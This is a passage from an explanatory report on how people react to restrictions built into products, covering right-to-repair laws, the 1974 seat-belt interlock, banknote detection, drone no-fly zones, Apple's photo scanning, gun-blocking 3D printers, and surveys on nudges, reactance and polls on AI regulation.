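The 2020 vote is better evidence because both sides campaigned hard. It concerned the data that cars send wirelessly to their makers. The proposal would let owners see the mechanical data in a phone app and let a garage of their choice read it and send commands to the car. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Question 1, "Right to Repair Law" Vehicle Data Access Requirement Initiative* reports that supporters, mostly funded by sellers of car parts and their trade groups, raised $24.9 million. Opponents, mostly funded by carmakers, raised $26.6 million and warned that hackers and stalkers could use the data to track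 drivers. The proposal won 75% of the vote. Even if the opponents' campaign accounts for the entire drop from 2012, it changed the minds of only about one voter in nine.

The carmakers sued within weeks, and the state did not start enforcing the law until June 2023. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2025, but the carmakers appealed. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) reports that at a hearing in February 2026 a judge said she was "troubled" by parts of the law, and the court urged the two sides to negotiate. The state's attorney general rejected the idea of a compromise. The court had still not ruled in late August, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026).

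Repair laws for electronics took longer to pass. Twenty states considered bills in 2019, but companies including Apple, Microsoft and Deere opposed them, and none had become law when Perzanowski wrote. By October 2025 Consumer Reports counted eight states with repair laws, home to about a third of Americans. Kansas passed a repair law in 2026 that applies to equipment made for sale there from July 2027.

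These laws treat parts pairing differently. In 2024 Oregon became the first state to ban pairing that stops a replacement part from working properly. Apple had supported a repair law in California but opposed Oregon's because it would force phones to accept parts of unknown origin. Texas, whose law took effect in September 2026, lets manufacturers require remote authorisation before a part or tool works, according to the Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026). A repair shop there may be able to buy a part but still need the maker's permission to use it. An EU directive that member states had to apply from July 2026 forbids makers of phones and some other products from using hardware or software to obstruct repair without a legitimate and objective reason.

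Governments have done little to enforce American repair laws. In Texas, Connecticut and Kansas, only the state attorney general can act against a manufacturer. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reported in September that no state with a repair law had seen enforcement.

Federal copyright law can also hinder repairs, because section 1201 restricts bypassing digital locks. The US Copyright Office can recommend exemptions, and as of November it planned to recommend renewing the one for repairs to consumer devices. The exemption protects people who break a lock to fix a device, but it doesn't let companies sell them the tools for it.

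Farmers have won more. In April 2026 Deere settled for $99 million with farmers who had sued it over repairs. In July it settled a separate case with five states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, reports that Deere had called the case baseless and denied restricting competition.

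The settlement requires Deere to offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers by the end of 2026, according to the FTC's *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026). Deere must set fair prices that take account of what farmers can afford. For ten years it must also share new repair tools once more than half of its American dealers have them. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when the two sides announced it.

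Deere can keep its software in the repair process. A tractor may still need reprogramming after a repair, but the farmer will be able to do it without a dealer. Farmers complained mainly about delays and high bills, and access to the tools could solve both even though Deere still designs the system.

### The makers' defence

Apple told California lawmakers that people could injure themselves replacing an iPhone battery, and told Nebraska lawmakers that a repair law would attract hackers to the state. Perzanowski considers many such warnings alarmist but finds the safety argument more plausible for medical devices, where makers fear that untrained people will fit unsuitable parts. But the US Food and Drug Administration reported in 2018 that many independent medical device repairers do safe, high-quality work and that health care depends on them. When Los Angeles received 170 broken ventilators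 during the Covid pandemic, a company that makes fuel-cell generators repaired them within days.

Security is a better reason to pair parts that control access to the device. In 2016, iPhones that independent shops had repaired would not start and displayed only "error 53", because they had detected a fingerprint reader that did not match. Apple's concern was valid, since someone could in principle fit a reader designed to let them in. But the phone only needed to ignore the new reader and ask for the passcode. Apple soon released an update that did this and got the phones working again.

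Pairing can also protect owners against theft, because the parts of a stolen phone are worth less if other phones reject them. Apple extended its anti-theft lock to parts in 2024. But to deter thieves, a maker only needs to block parts from phones that their owners have locked, not new batteries from other companies.

The carmakers' warning about hackers was also partly right. In June 2023 the federal road safety agency told carmakers not to comply with the Massachusetts law, because a system that lets outsiders send commands to a car could be dangerous. Two months later it dropped its objection after working out safer ways to comply with the state, such as a short-range wireless connection that works only near the car. The risk therefore justifies some restriction for fingerprint readers, stolen parts and cars, but a narrower one than the makers first chose or defended.

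Record companies defended copy protection as a way to reduce piracy. They blamed illegal copying for the fall in American music sales from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7.7 billion in 2009. Most of the studies Zhang reviews find that piracy replaced some sales, although several that measured file sharing directly found no significant effect. But locking the songs sold online could do little to stop piracy, because anyone could copy the same songs from CDs to a computer. Sony tried to prevent this in 2005 with CDs that secretly installed software on customers' computers, but it had to recall them. Copy protection is easier to justify for streaming, because without it a customer could subscribe for a month, download thousands of songs, cancel and keep them all.

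### Why restricted products still sell

Nintendo has sold more than 150 million Switch consoles, which are built to run only software Nintendo has approved. Netflix, whose films are copy-protected, passed 300 million subscribers in 2024. Apple sold 218 million iPhones in 2018, when it allowed owners to install apps only from its own store. These customers may not have approved of the restrictions, but evidently did not object strongly enough to go without the products.

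Streaming probably succeeds partly because customers know they are renting the music, so it seems fair that it stops playing when they stop paying. People who buy a song or a book expect to keep it. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the company that sold them did not have the rights. Amazon refunded the money, but customers were so angry that its founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised. Still, people go on buying locked e-books, consoles and phones, so the difference between renting and owning explains only part of why they accept some restrictions and resist others.

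Many restrictions also come with a benefit or a lower price. A music subscription costs about as much per month as one album and gives access to millions of songs. Console makers have often sold their machines at or below cost and made the money back on games. The printer maker Lexmark sold toner cartridges at full price, or at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark, and it enforced the agreement with a chip. HP's customers had also bought cheap printers, but in 2016 HP blocked cartridges they were already using. A discount probably makes a restriction more acceptable if buyers know about the restriction before they pay.

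Another explanation is that few owners run into the restrictions. Most people who buy a console never want to write their own games for it, and most iPhone owners can find the apps they need in Apple's store. Repairs affect more people. Perzanowski cites an estimate that 50 million Americans break a phone screen every year. But the need for a repair comes long after the purchase. A survey about repair makes people think about a broken phone, but when they choose a new one they are probably thinking about the camera and the price. That would explain how most people can object to repair restrictions and still buy phones that have them.

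Lack of choice matters most for farm machinery. Few companies make large tractors, and a farmer who has spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on one can't easily switch brands. Phone buyers had more choice, at least over apps. Most Android phones let owners install apps from outside the official store, but hundreds of millions of people still bought iPhones, which restrict this.

In June 2013 Microsoft announced that its new console, the Xbox One, would have to connect to the internet at least once every 24 hours, and that game publishers could restrict the resale of games on disc. Earlier Xbox consoles had also run only approved games, and most players had protested little, but they had always been free to sell a disc or lend it to a friend. Sony promised that owners of its rival console, the PlayStation 4, could still do both. Microsoft dropped both rules within two weeks, along with a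 planned feature that would have let up to ten family members share a collection of games.

Players had for years put up with rules that served the same companies, so who benefited can't alone explain why they rejected the new ones. The new rules would have taken away something players were used to doing, and this time they could buy a different console.

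## How have people reacted to devices that block unsafe actions?

Devices that prevent deaths or crimes can also be unpopular, even among the people whose lives they could save. The United States required such a device in almost every new car of the 1974 model year, and Congress ended the requirement within 15 months. Players had a more obvious reason to resent Microsoft's Xbox rules, which would have protected the income of game publishers.

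### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

An interlock stops a machine from working until a safety condition is met. From August 1973, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required one in all new cars without automatic protection such as air bags. The engine would not start until the driver and any front-seat passenger had put on their seat belts.

NHTSA had a strong case. Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, a survey for the agency, cite an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 road deaths of 1972. In cars built before that year, only about one person in five wore a lap belt and one in twenty a shoulder belt. The cars of 1972 and 1973 had a warning light and buzzer, but owners could easily silence them for good. The interlock made this harder by checking the order of events at every start:

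1. A sensor in the seat detects that someone has sat down.
2. A circuit waits for that person to pull out or buckle the belt. A belt that was already out does not count.
3. The circuit then lets the starter motor turn.
4. If the driver turns the key too early, a light and buzzer come on and the engine stays off.

NHTSA did little testing beforehand. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review that Congress requested, found only one earlier interlock study funded by NHTSA, which used rental cars. Drivers with no reminder wore belts on 23% of trips. A light and buzzer raised this to about 50% and an interlock to 56%, but the difference between the two could have been due to chance. About a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, and this prediction proved accurate.

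### Belt use rose, then fell

In February 1974, observers in 19 cities found that 64% of drivers and front passengers in 1974 cars wore both belts, compared with 3% in 1973 cars. The figure for 1974 cars dropped to 41% by the autumn and 35% by June 1975 (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976, *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*).

These figures exaggerate the effect of the interlock, because the 1974 cars also had a new belt that joined the lap and shoulder parts. In older cars the two were often separate, and many people fastened only the lap belt. Counting everyone who wore at least a lap belt gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, belt use in February 1974 was 76% in 1974 cars and 27% in 1973 cars. In June 1975 it was 43% and 20%. A separate study of six urban areas, described by the Transportation Research Board, found 59% and 28%. The interlock therefore got many people to wear belts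 who would not have otherwise, and even after many owners had disconnected it, belt use in the 1974 cars was still about double that in the 1973 cars.

### Who disabled it, and why

Westefeld and Phillips also report telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. Of these drivers, 33% said that someone had disabled the interlock in their car, and another 13% said they sometimes or usually tricked it. A further 23% had a working interlock and wanted to disable it, but nearly nine in ten of these had never got round to it. The share reporting a disabled interlock rose with length of ownership, from 30% among people who had owned the car for up to six months to 40% among those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months.

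Overall, 59% of drivers had an unfavourable impression of the interlock and 36% a favourable one. Opposition was strongest among people who usually drove without a belt, 87% of whom disliked it, but 41% of those who usually wore both belts disliked it too.

The drivers who bypassed the interlock mostly gave practical reasons. Inconvenience and physical discomfort were each mentioned by 12% of all drivers, and short trips by 11%. Only 5% said they opposed it on principle. Some drivers who complained of inconvenience may also have felt what psychologists call reactance, the urge to win back a lost freedom. But the belt itself was a large part of the problem. Only 31% of drivers called the shoulder belt comfortable. Among drivers with the most complaints about comfort, 7% usually wore both belts, compared with 72% of those with no complaints.

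The interlock also caused problems for drivers who wore their belts. Faults were reported by 19% of drivers, and 9% said that the car would not start even after they had fastened the belt. About half of the drivers with faults were still driving with them. A dog or a heavy bag on the passenger seat could register as a passenger without a belt. Some people only wanted to warm up the engine, work on it or move the car in the driveway, and 6% of all drivers gave this as a reason for bypassing the interlock.

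Even when the seat belt interlock worked perfectly, it stopped people from driving unbelted, which was legal. No American state required adults to wear seat belts until New York passed a law in 1984.

### How Congress ended the mandate

Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that House members, impressed by the volume and vehemence of drivers' letters of complaint, voted 339 to 49 for an amendment to end the requirement. People who write to Congress are usually angrier than average, but the survey suggests that most people agreed with them.

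President Gerald Ford signed the final act in October 1974. It barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, as the Transportation Research Board explains. Carmakers could still install interlocks. Ford (1974), in *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, urged Americans to wear their belts but called the interlock "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

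NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and buzzer that lasted four to eight seconds. The new warning had almost no effect. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of people driving rental cars with the warning wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of those driving cars without one.

A different reminder did much better. For a short time carmakers sold 1975 models with the interlock disconnected but with a warning that continued until the driver fastened the belt. Like the interlock, it checked that the driver sat down first. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed owners of 1975 cars about the system that came with the car:

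| System in the car when new | Drivers who said they wore a belt | Drivers who said the system no longer worked because of a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Warning until the driver fastens the belt | 70% | 20% |
| Interlock | 50% | 36% |
| Warning for 4 to 8 seconds | 33% | 4% |
| No warning | 24% | Not applicable |

The comparison is imperfect because only 326 of the drivers had the lasting warning, the researchers did not assign the systems at random, and owners had to remember which system their car came with. But the four groups ranked in the same order in roadside observations of some of the same drivers. If the result is right, a device that let people drive off without a belt got more of them to wear one than a device that stopped them from driving off, probably because fewer owners disabled the less restrictive device.

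### Did the interlock serve its owner?

The interlock was meant to protect the people in the car, but it fits the definition of an owner-serving restriction only awkwardly. It protected owners from their own decisions rather than from someone else, as disk encryption does with thieves. It also fails the test of whether owners would choose to keep it, since more than half had disabled it or wanted to. NHTSA was thinking of the lives it would save, but for an owner the benefit was a small reduction in a risk that seemed remote, and the nuisance came with every trip.

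Americans did not object to every government safety requirement for cars. In a 1978 survey cited by the Transportation Research Board, they preferred by two to one that the government require automatic crash protection rather than use technology or fines to force people to wear seat belts. An air bag protects the same person as an interlock, but the driver doesn't have to do anything for it to work.

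Yet nearly every state later passed a law fining people who didn't wear seat belts, and belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992. Such a law requires the same behaviour as an interlock, but it doesn't strand a driver whose sensor has failed, and few police officers would fine someone for moving a car in a driveway without a belt. The laws also came a decade after the interlock, following a large lobbying campaign by carmakers, so the difference between law and hardware may explain only part of why people accepted the laws more readily.

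Interlocks have remained unpopular. The board's 2004 review drew on interviews about a device that would stop unbelted drivers from putting the car in gear. More than 85% of people thought it would be effective but fewer than half found it acceptable, according to the National Academies, the board's parent organisation. Congress has since lifted the limit on buzzers but kept the ban on requiring interlocks. A January 2025 NHTSA rule requires front-seat warnings to continue until people fasten their belts, but still lets them drive (Federal Register, 2025). NHTSA (2026) later gave carmakers more time to comply.

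### Copiers and software that recognise banknotes

Banknote detection in copiers protects the public and central banks. Copier owners gain nothing from it directly, but there has been little protest.

Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, noticed that notes from several countries carried the same pattern of small circles and that a copier reacted to it. Image-editing programs use a separate system from the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, an association of central banks. If a user opens a scan of a protected banknote, the program blocks processing of the image.

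Adobe added this check to Photoshop in 2003 without telling customers. Some of them found it in January 2004 and complained about censorship on the company's message boards, asking what kinds of image Adobe would block next. Adobe said it had acted at the request of the central banks, which had supplied the check as finished code and kept its workings secret even from Adobe. The complaints soon died down, and Adobe kept the check.

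Photoshop's refusal to open scans of banknotes blocks some lawful work. American law lets people print colour pictures of banknotes if the picture is one-sided and clearly larger or smaller than the real note, so an advertising designer may have a legal use for a scan that Photoshop rejects. There is no good public count of how often this happens. But few people edit pictures of money, and those who do can use another program or ask a central bank for an approved image.

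Unlike most rule-makers, central banks design the thing they want machines to recognise, so they can print marks on banknotes that appear on almost nothing else. These marks keep mistakes rare and make it hard to extend the rule to other images without anyone noticing.

Most owners have probably never heard of the check, so their silence is only weak evidence of approval, as with the recovery keys that Windows sends to Microsoft. But the customers who found out in 2004 could have started a campaign and did not.

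### Drones that would not enter restricted airspace

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, began programming them in 2013 to stay out of areas such as the airspace around airports. The drone compared its satellite position with a stored map and would not take off in a forbidden zone or fly into one. In some zones owners could unlock the drone themselves after verifying their identity, but around the most sensitive sites they had to apply to DJI and wait. DJI set these rules itself, without any American law requiring them, and its map did not always match that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. A pilot with the FAA's permission to fly could still be unable to take off.

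In January 2025 DJI replaced its drones' flight blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, and adopted the FAA's map. It said the blocks had delayed lawful flights, including those of rescue services, but didn't say how many. It also argued that regulators now had their own rules and that the responsibility belonged to the pilot. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that the change could have a large effect on safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace rules. A few days before the change, a small drone had damaged a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. Commercial drone pilots had complained about the blocks for years, but owners in general did not revolt. DJI was also under heavy political pressure in the United States at the time, so its decision doesn't show how much the complaints mattered.

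### Apple's plan to check photos

Apple announced in August 2021 that American iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before the photos were uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with a list from child-protection organisations. Apple would be able to see the matching photos only after about 30 matches, and an employee would check them before the company reported the account. The plan would have reported people instead of blocking them, but it too would have used a device to act against an owner who did harm with it.

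Apple's plan to scan iCloud photos seemed to limit wrongful flags and leave owners a choice. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year, and owners could avoid the check by not using iCloud for photos. Even so, more than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan, and EFF gathered thousands of signatures against it. Critics feared above all that governments would order Apple to scan for other images, such as political ones. Apple promised to refuse, but critics doubted that it always could. The company postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. It later gave a reason similar to its critics' argument, saying that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance.

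For years, other companies had searched for the same images in photos that customers stored on their servers, and this caused far less anger. Where the search happened seems to have mattered. Many people accept that a company inspects what they put on its computers, but they think of a phone as theirs. However, the evidence comes mainly from campaigners and security experts, and Apple withdrew the plan before ordinary owners could show whether they would leave the scanning on.

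### Cars that stop drunk drivers

In the infrastructure act of November 2021, Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology must work without the driver doing anything special, such as blowing into a tube. Developers are working on sensors that measure alcohol in the air near the driver or through a fingertip, and on cameras that watch the eyes. NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline for writing the rule. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", but the House voted 229 to 201 in 2023 against blocking funding for the rule, and rejected a similar proposal in January 2026.

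Owners would have no right to refuse the technology. Unlike the seat-belt interlock, it would block drunk driving, which is already a crime nationwide and kills other people as well as drivers. That may help it politically, but its reception will probably depend on how often it stops sober people. Americans make several hundred million car trips a day, so a system that was wrong once in 10,000 trips would wrongly stop tens of thousands of drivers every day. The House voted in 1974 after drivers had lived with the seat-belt interlock for a year, whereas the recent votes concern a device that has not yet stopped anyone. States already require breath-testing interlocks for many people convicted of drunk driving, which are less contentious because they don't affect everyone else.

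### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

A 3D printer builds objects from a digital design, usually in plastic, and some people use one to make guns without serial numbers. In 2026, two large states passed laws that could require new printers to block gun designs. New York's governor signed the first in May. According to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), software would compare every design with a library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. A panel of experts has to set the standard, and the requirement would start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the panel decides that the technology is not ready.

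California's bill, AB 2047, changed substantially in the legislature. An early version would have made it a crime for owners to disable the blocking software to make guns, according to 3D Printing Industry. EFF argued that this would in effect criminalise independent printer software, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. Dozens of people spoke at one late hearing, all against the bill, according to the campaigner who led the opposition. This is weak evidence of what the general public thinks, because printer owners had the most reason to attend. The bill's supporters included the California Police Chiefs Association, the California Medical Association and the city of Los Angeles, according to Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control.

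In August California lawmakers dropped the fixed deadlines of 2028 and 2029, as Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* explains. The state will now wait for ASTM International, a private standards organisation, to publish a standard for gun-blocking technology. California's Department of Justice will then have two years to adopt it. The Assembly approved the final version of the bill 60 to 18, and it became law on September 26, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that printers people already own are exempt. So at the end of 2026 both states have a law, but neither yet requires any printer to refuse a job.

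The main technical dispute is whether 3D printers can block gun parts without also blocking harmless ones. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) argues that no reliable test is possible because gun parts often have the same shape as harmless parts, and that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard. A company that sells shape-matching software told ABC News that its technology is ready. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation but expects it to fail, because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere, and stricter filters will block more lawful objects.

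Even a fairly accurate filter for gun parts could annoy a lot of people. Suppose that one design in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the filter catches every gun part but rejects 1% of everything else. It would refuse about 100 lawful prints for each gun part it stopped. Banknote detection avoids this problem because it looks for marks printed on the notes, but nobody can make gun designers mark their files.

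### What the accepted devices have in common

| Restriction | How often does it block a lawful act? | Could the owner refuse it? | Who set the rule? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | At every attempt to drive without a belt; 9% of drivers also reported refusals with the belt on | No | NHTSA | Congress ended the mandate |
| Banknote detection | Rarely, for most owners | Only by using another product | Central banks | Brief complaints |
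| Drone no-fly limits | Often enough to delay some professionals; no public rate | In some zones | DJI | DJI switched to warnings in the United States |
| Apple's photo check | It would have blocked nothing; Apple expected almost no false reports | Yes, by not using iCloud for photos | Apple and child-protection groups | Apple withdrew it before launch |
| Impaired-driving technology | Unknown | No | Congress and NHTSA | The House kept the funding; NHTSA missed its deadline |
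| Gun-blocking printers | Unknown | Owners of existing printers in California are exempt | State lawmakers, with experts or ASTM | Two states passed laws; no printer has to block anything yet |

How often a restriction gets in the way of ordinary, lawful use is a better guide to people's reactions than whom it protects. The interlock protected the people in the car, but it got in their way several times a day and failed. Banknote detection has lasted for more than 20 years, although it protects people other than the owner, and it may never affect a particular owner. DJI's limits were somewhere in between, and the complaints came mostly from professionals, who ran into them most.

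Apple's plan doesn't fit this explanation, since it would hardly ever have affected an innocent owner. People objected to what the list might contain later and to who could change it. Nobody disputes central banks' right to decide what counts as a banknote, and the rule covers nothing else. Apple had no comparable authority over what people may keep on their phones. DJI had a related problem, because it enforced its own map in airspace the FAA already regulated.

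Being able to refuse a restriction seems to matter less than one might expect. Owners rejected Apple's check even though they could have avoided it, while few people minded that Photoshop's can't be turned off. But of the seat-belt systems, drivers were more likely to leave in place the warning they could ignore. Being able to refuse may matter most when a restriction comes up often.

These are only six cases, and half of them have never operated. They differ from one another in several ways at once, so other explanations could fit equally well. They are also a biased sample of famous cases, because journalists and historians write about devices that cause a fight. The list leaves out vehicle emissions controls, for example, and the many interlocks that nobody argues about, such as the one that stops a microwave oven when someone opens its door. In 2008 Congress, which had banned mandatory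 seat-belt interlocks, passed a law requiring a different interlock, which keeps a new car with an automatic gearbox in park unless the driver presses the brake. It protects children who might set a parked car rolling, and most drivers already have their foot on the brake when they shift out of park.

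## What do surveys and experiments show about accepting limits that protect others?

Surveys and experiments give researchers more control than historical cases do. Researchers can describe the same machine twice and change only whom it protects, or compare rules that differ mainly in how much choice they leave people. But participants are answering about situations they have only imagined.

### Self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers

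In six online surveys, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car can avoid hitting ten pedestrians only by swerving and killing its own passenger. The surveys are reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

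In a survey of 182 people, 76% said that the more moral choice was for the car to sacrifice its passenger. Another survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians who would be saved. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval was already strong for saving five.

In two surveys, participants tended to approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but were much less keen to buy one. In one survey, 267 people shared out 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The self-sacrificing version got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. A further 259 people imagined themselves in such a car, some of them with a relative. Those who pictured a relative beside them still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral, rating it at about 60 on a 100-point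 scale. When asked how likely they were to buy each kind of car, they gave a median of 19 to the self-sacrificing car and 50 to one that protected its passengers at all costs.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted to choose a car that puts its own passengers first. Governments often deal with such problems through rules that bind everyone, such as requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school. Participants did not want such a rule for cars. In a survey of 376 people, agreement with a legal requirement to minimise deaths averaged only about 40 out of 100, even when the car would save ten lives. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

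The earlier survey found a similar drop, from 50 to 19, without mentioning regulation, so resentment of government may not explain that last result. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different people and scenarios, but it suggests that people disliked the prospect of dying in their own car more than the idea of a government requiring it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a mandate could increase deaths overall if it made people slower to switch to cars that crash less often.

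*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) offers a more optimistic interpretation of the same data. It argues that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised deaths, and that the preference for self-protection appeared when they imagined passengers. Such a car would also sacrifice its occupants only to save a larger number of people outside, so a full car would rarely do it. If this is right, buyers were mainly protecting their families. However, the paper reinterprets old results and adds no new experiment.

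The participants were not a representative sample, and none was choosing a real self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues also caution that opinions about such a new issue may change. Few restrictions put as much at stake for the owner as a car that might sacrifice its passengers. A 3D printer that wrongly rejects a design, for example, wastes an afternoon. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people treat their own devices differently from other people's, but weaker evidence of how large the difference would be for an ordinary restriction.

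### Nudges that help the chooser or help society

A nudge is much milder than a limit because it steers a choice without forbidding any option, for example by making one option the default. In 2015 William Hagman and colleagues described various nudges to 952 people in Sweden and the United States, who rated how acceptable and how intrusive each one was. Large majorities in both countries supported many of them. But people preferred "pro-self" nudges, which help the person making the choice, to "pro-social" ones, which help society, according to a later summary by Hagman et al. in *Effect of paternalistic alternatives on attitudes toward default nudges*. Enrolling workers in a pension by default is pro-self, and registering people as organ donors by default is pro-social.

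This is some of the most direct evidence that people care who benefits, because none of the nudges forced anyone to do anything. The test is imperfect, since pensions and organ donation differ in more than who benefits, and people may have strong feelings about only one of them. The preference also didn't mean that people rejected pro-social nudges.

Support for nudges in general is less certain. Surveys in more than a dozen countries found broad support, strongest in China and South Korea. But *Low support for nudging among Swedes in a population-representative sample* casts doubt on the favourable picture in Sweden, one of the two countries Hagman's team had studied.

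### Support falls as rules become stricter

*Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 200 studies of public opinion on policies about smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise. It sorted the policies into those that give information, those that change incentives, such as taxes, and those that restrict or remove a choice. Support was generally higher for the less intrusive policies, and the most popular ones were often the least effective. In one poll, 82% favoured labels on drinks but only 45% favoured a minimum price for alcohol.

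Strict rules can be popular too. Of the 105 studies that measured support for particular policies, 99 found a majority in favour of some form of intervention, and support was especially high for restrictions on smoking. Support depended heavily on who would have to change. Non-smokers were more willing than smokers to restrict smoking, and most studies found that regular drinkers were less willing than others to restrict alcohol. People also preferred strict rules for businesses over strict rules for individuals. All four studies that asked about personal experience found more support for restrictions among people who had been harmed by smoking or drinking, either directly or through someone else's death.

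Smoking bans became more popular once they were in force, and smokers' opinions changed more than those of non-smokers. Diepeveen and colleagues suggest that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they already do, or simply favour the way things are. But three studies found that support for strict alcohol policies fell over time, and Americans did not come to accept the seat-belt interlock after a year of driving with it. Smoking bans may be easier to get used to because a smoker can step outside for a few minutes.

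Only ten of the 200 studies were designed as experiments, and stricter policies often also cost people more, so the review can't show that strictness alone reduces support. *A scoping review of studies applying the Nuffield's 'intervention ladder' framework*, which covers diet and exercise, also found the most support for mild measures such as information, but support didn't fall steadily as measures became more intrusive. Some studies found that people preferred a healthier default side dish in restaurants to less intrusive measures. In another study, separate bike lanes and a city-wide speed limit of 40 km/h had less support than more intrusive measures.

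Whether people accept a limit may depend more on how fair it seems than on how strict it is. In *Consumer Acceptance of Population-Level Intervention Strategies for Healthy Food Choices*, participants judged 128 systematically varied measures to encourage low-calorie snacks. How fair a measure seemed was the best predictor of whether they accepted it, ahead of how well they thought it would work for them or for society.

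*Solidarity or Self-Interest?* analysed a survey on alcohol policy that researchers sent to 3,400 people in Sweden in 2016 and 2017, and about half answered. Support for restrictions depended much more on whether people saw alcohol as a problem for society, and on their views about individual responsibility, than on their own interests. This seems to conflict with the car experiments, but an alcohol rule means a little lost money or convenience for most people, while the car could kill them. People may support a limit for other people's sake as long as they don't have to give up too much themselves.

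### Reactance

The American psychologist Jack Brehm developed the theory of reactance, the urge to regain a threatened freedom, in the 1960s. *Unveiling the effects of consumers' psychological distance on their reactance* (2022) breaks the process into four parts, which can be put in terms of a device:

1. The owner believes they are free to do something with it.
2. A restriction removes or threatens that freedom.
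3. The owner becomes uncomfortable or angry.
4. The owner tries to get the freedom back, perhaps with a bypass.

Reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person and when the threat seems more severe. According to the theory, people must first think they have the freedom, so a restriction should provoke less anger if it was there from the start or blocks something the owner never wanted to do. This fits the repair surveys, in which belief in a right to repair was strongest for digital cameras, a product older than many of the restrictions.

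*Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* (2026) cites meta-analyses that link a perceived threat to freedom with anger, negative thoughts and resistance. People can also come to like a forbidden activity more and do it more often, a "boomerang effect" described in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*. They may also think less of whoever is trying to influence them. Several studies of compulsory information technology, cited in *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*, found that reactance, the negative response to a threatened freedom, made people view the required behaviour more negatively and intend to do less of it.

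Even a mild measure can have this effect. In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) ran online experiments in three countries about hypothetical government nudges. Most participants accepted the nudges, but a substantial share would have preferred the government just to provide information. To avoid being steered, some even refused the option the government was promoting, although they would otherwise have chosen it.

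Under the basic theory, a restriction can cause reactance whether or not it serves someone else. People can resent losing a freedom even when the loss is for their own good, as many drivers did with the interlock. Who benefits could still matter indirectly, if people find it easier to see a restriction as fair when it protects them. But much of the research on reactance concerns persuasive messages, so it is only indirect evidence about locked devices.

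### Polls on limits to AI

Americans strongly support limits on AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 randomly sampled adults by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. But 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well, which could be a problem for any government rule.

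The most detailed polls come from the AI Policy Institute, which surveys voters to inform policymakers. In June 2026 it questioned 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). A week later, for *Export Control Toplines* (2026), it asked another 1,023 about controls on chips. Both samples came from online panels that people choose to join, so they are less reliable than random samples. The table also includes a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey.

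| Poll | Proposal | For | Against | Whom it would mainly restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% | AI developers |
| AI Policy Institute | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | 86% | 6% | Not specified |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% | AI developers |
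| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI instead of mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | AI developers |
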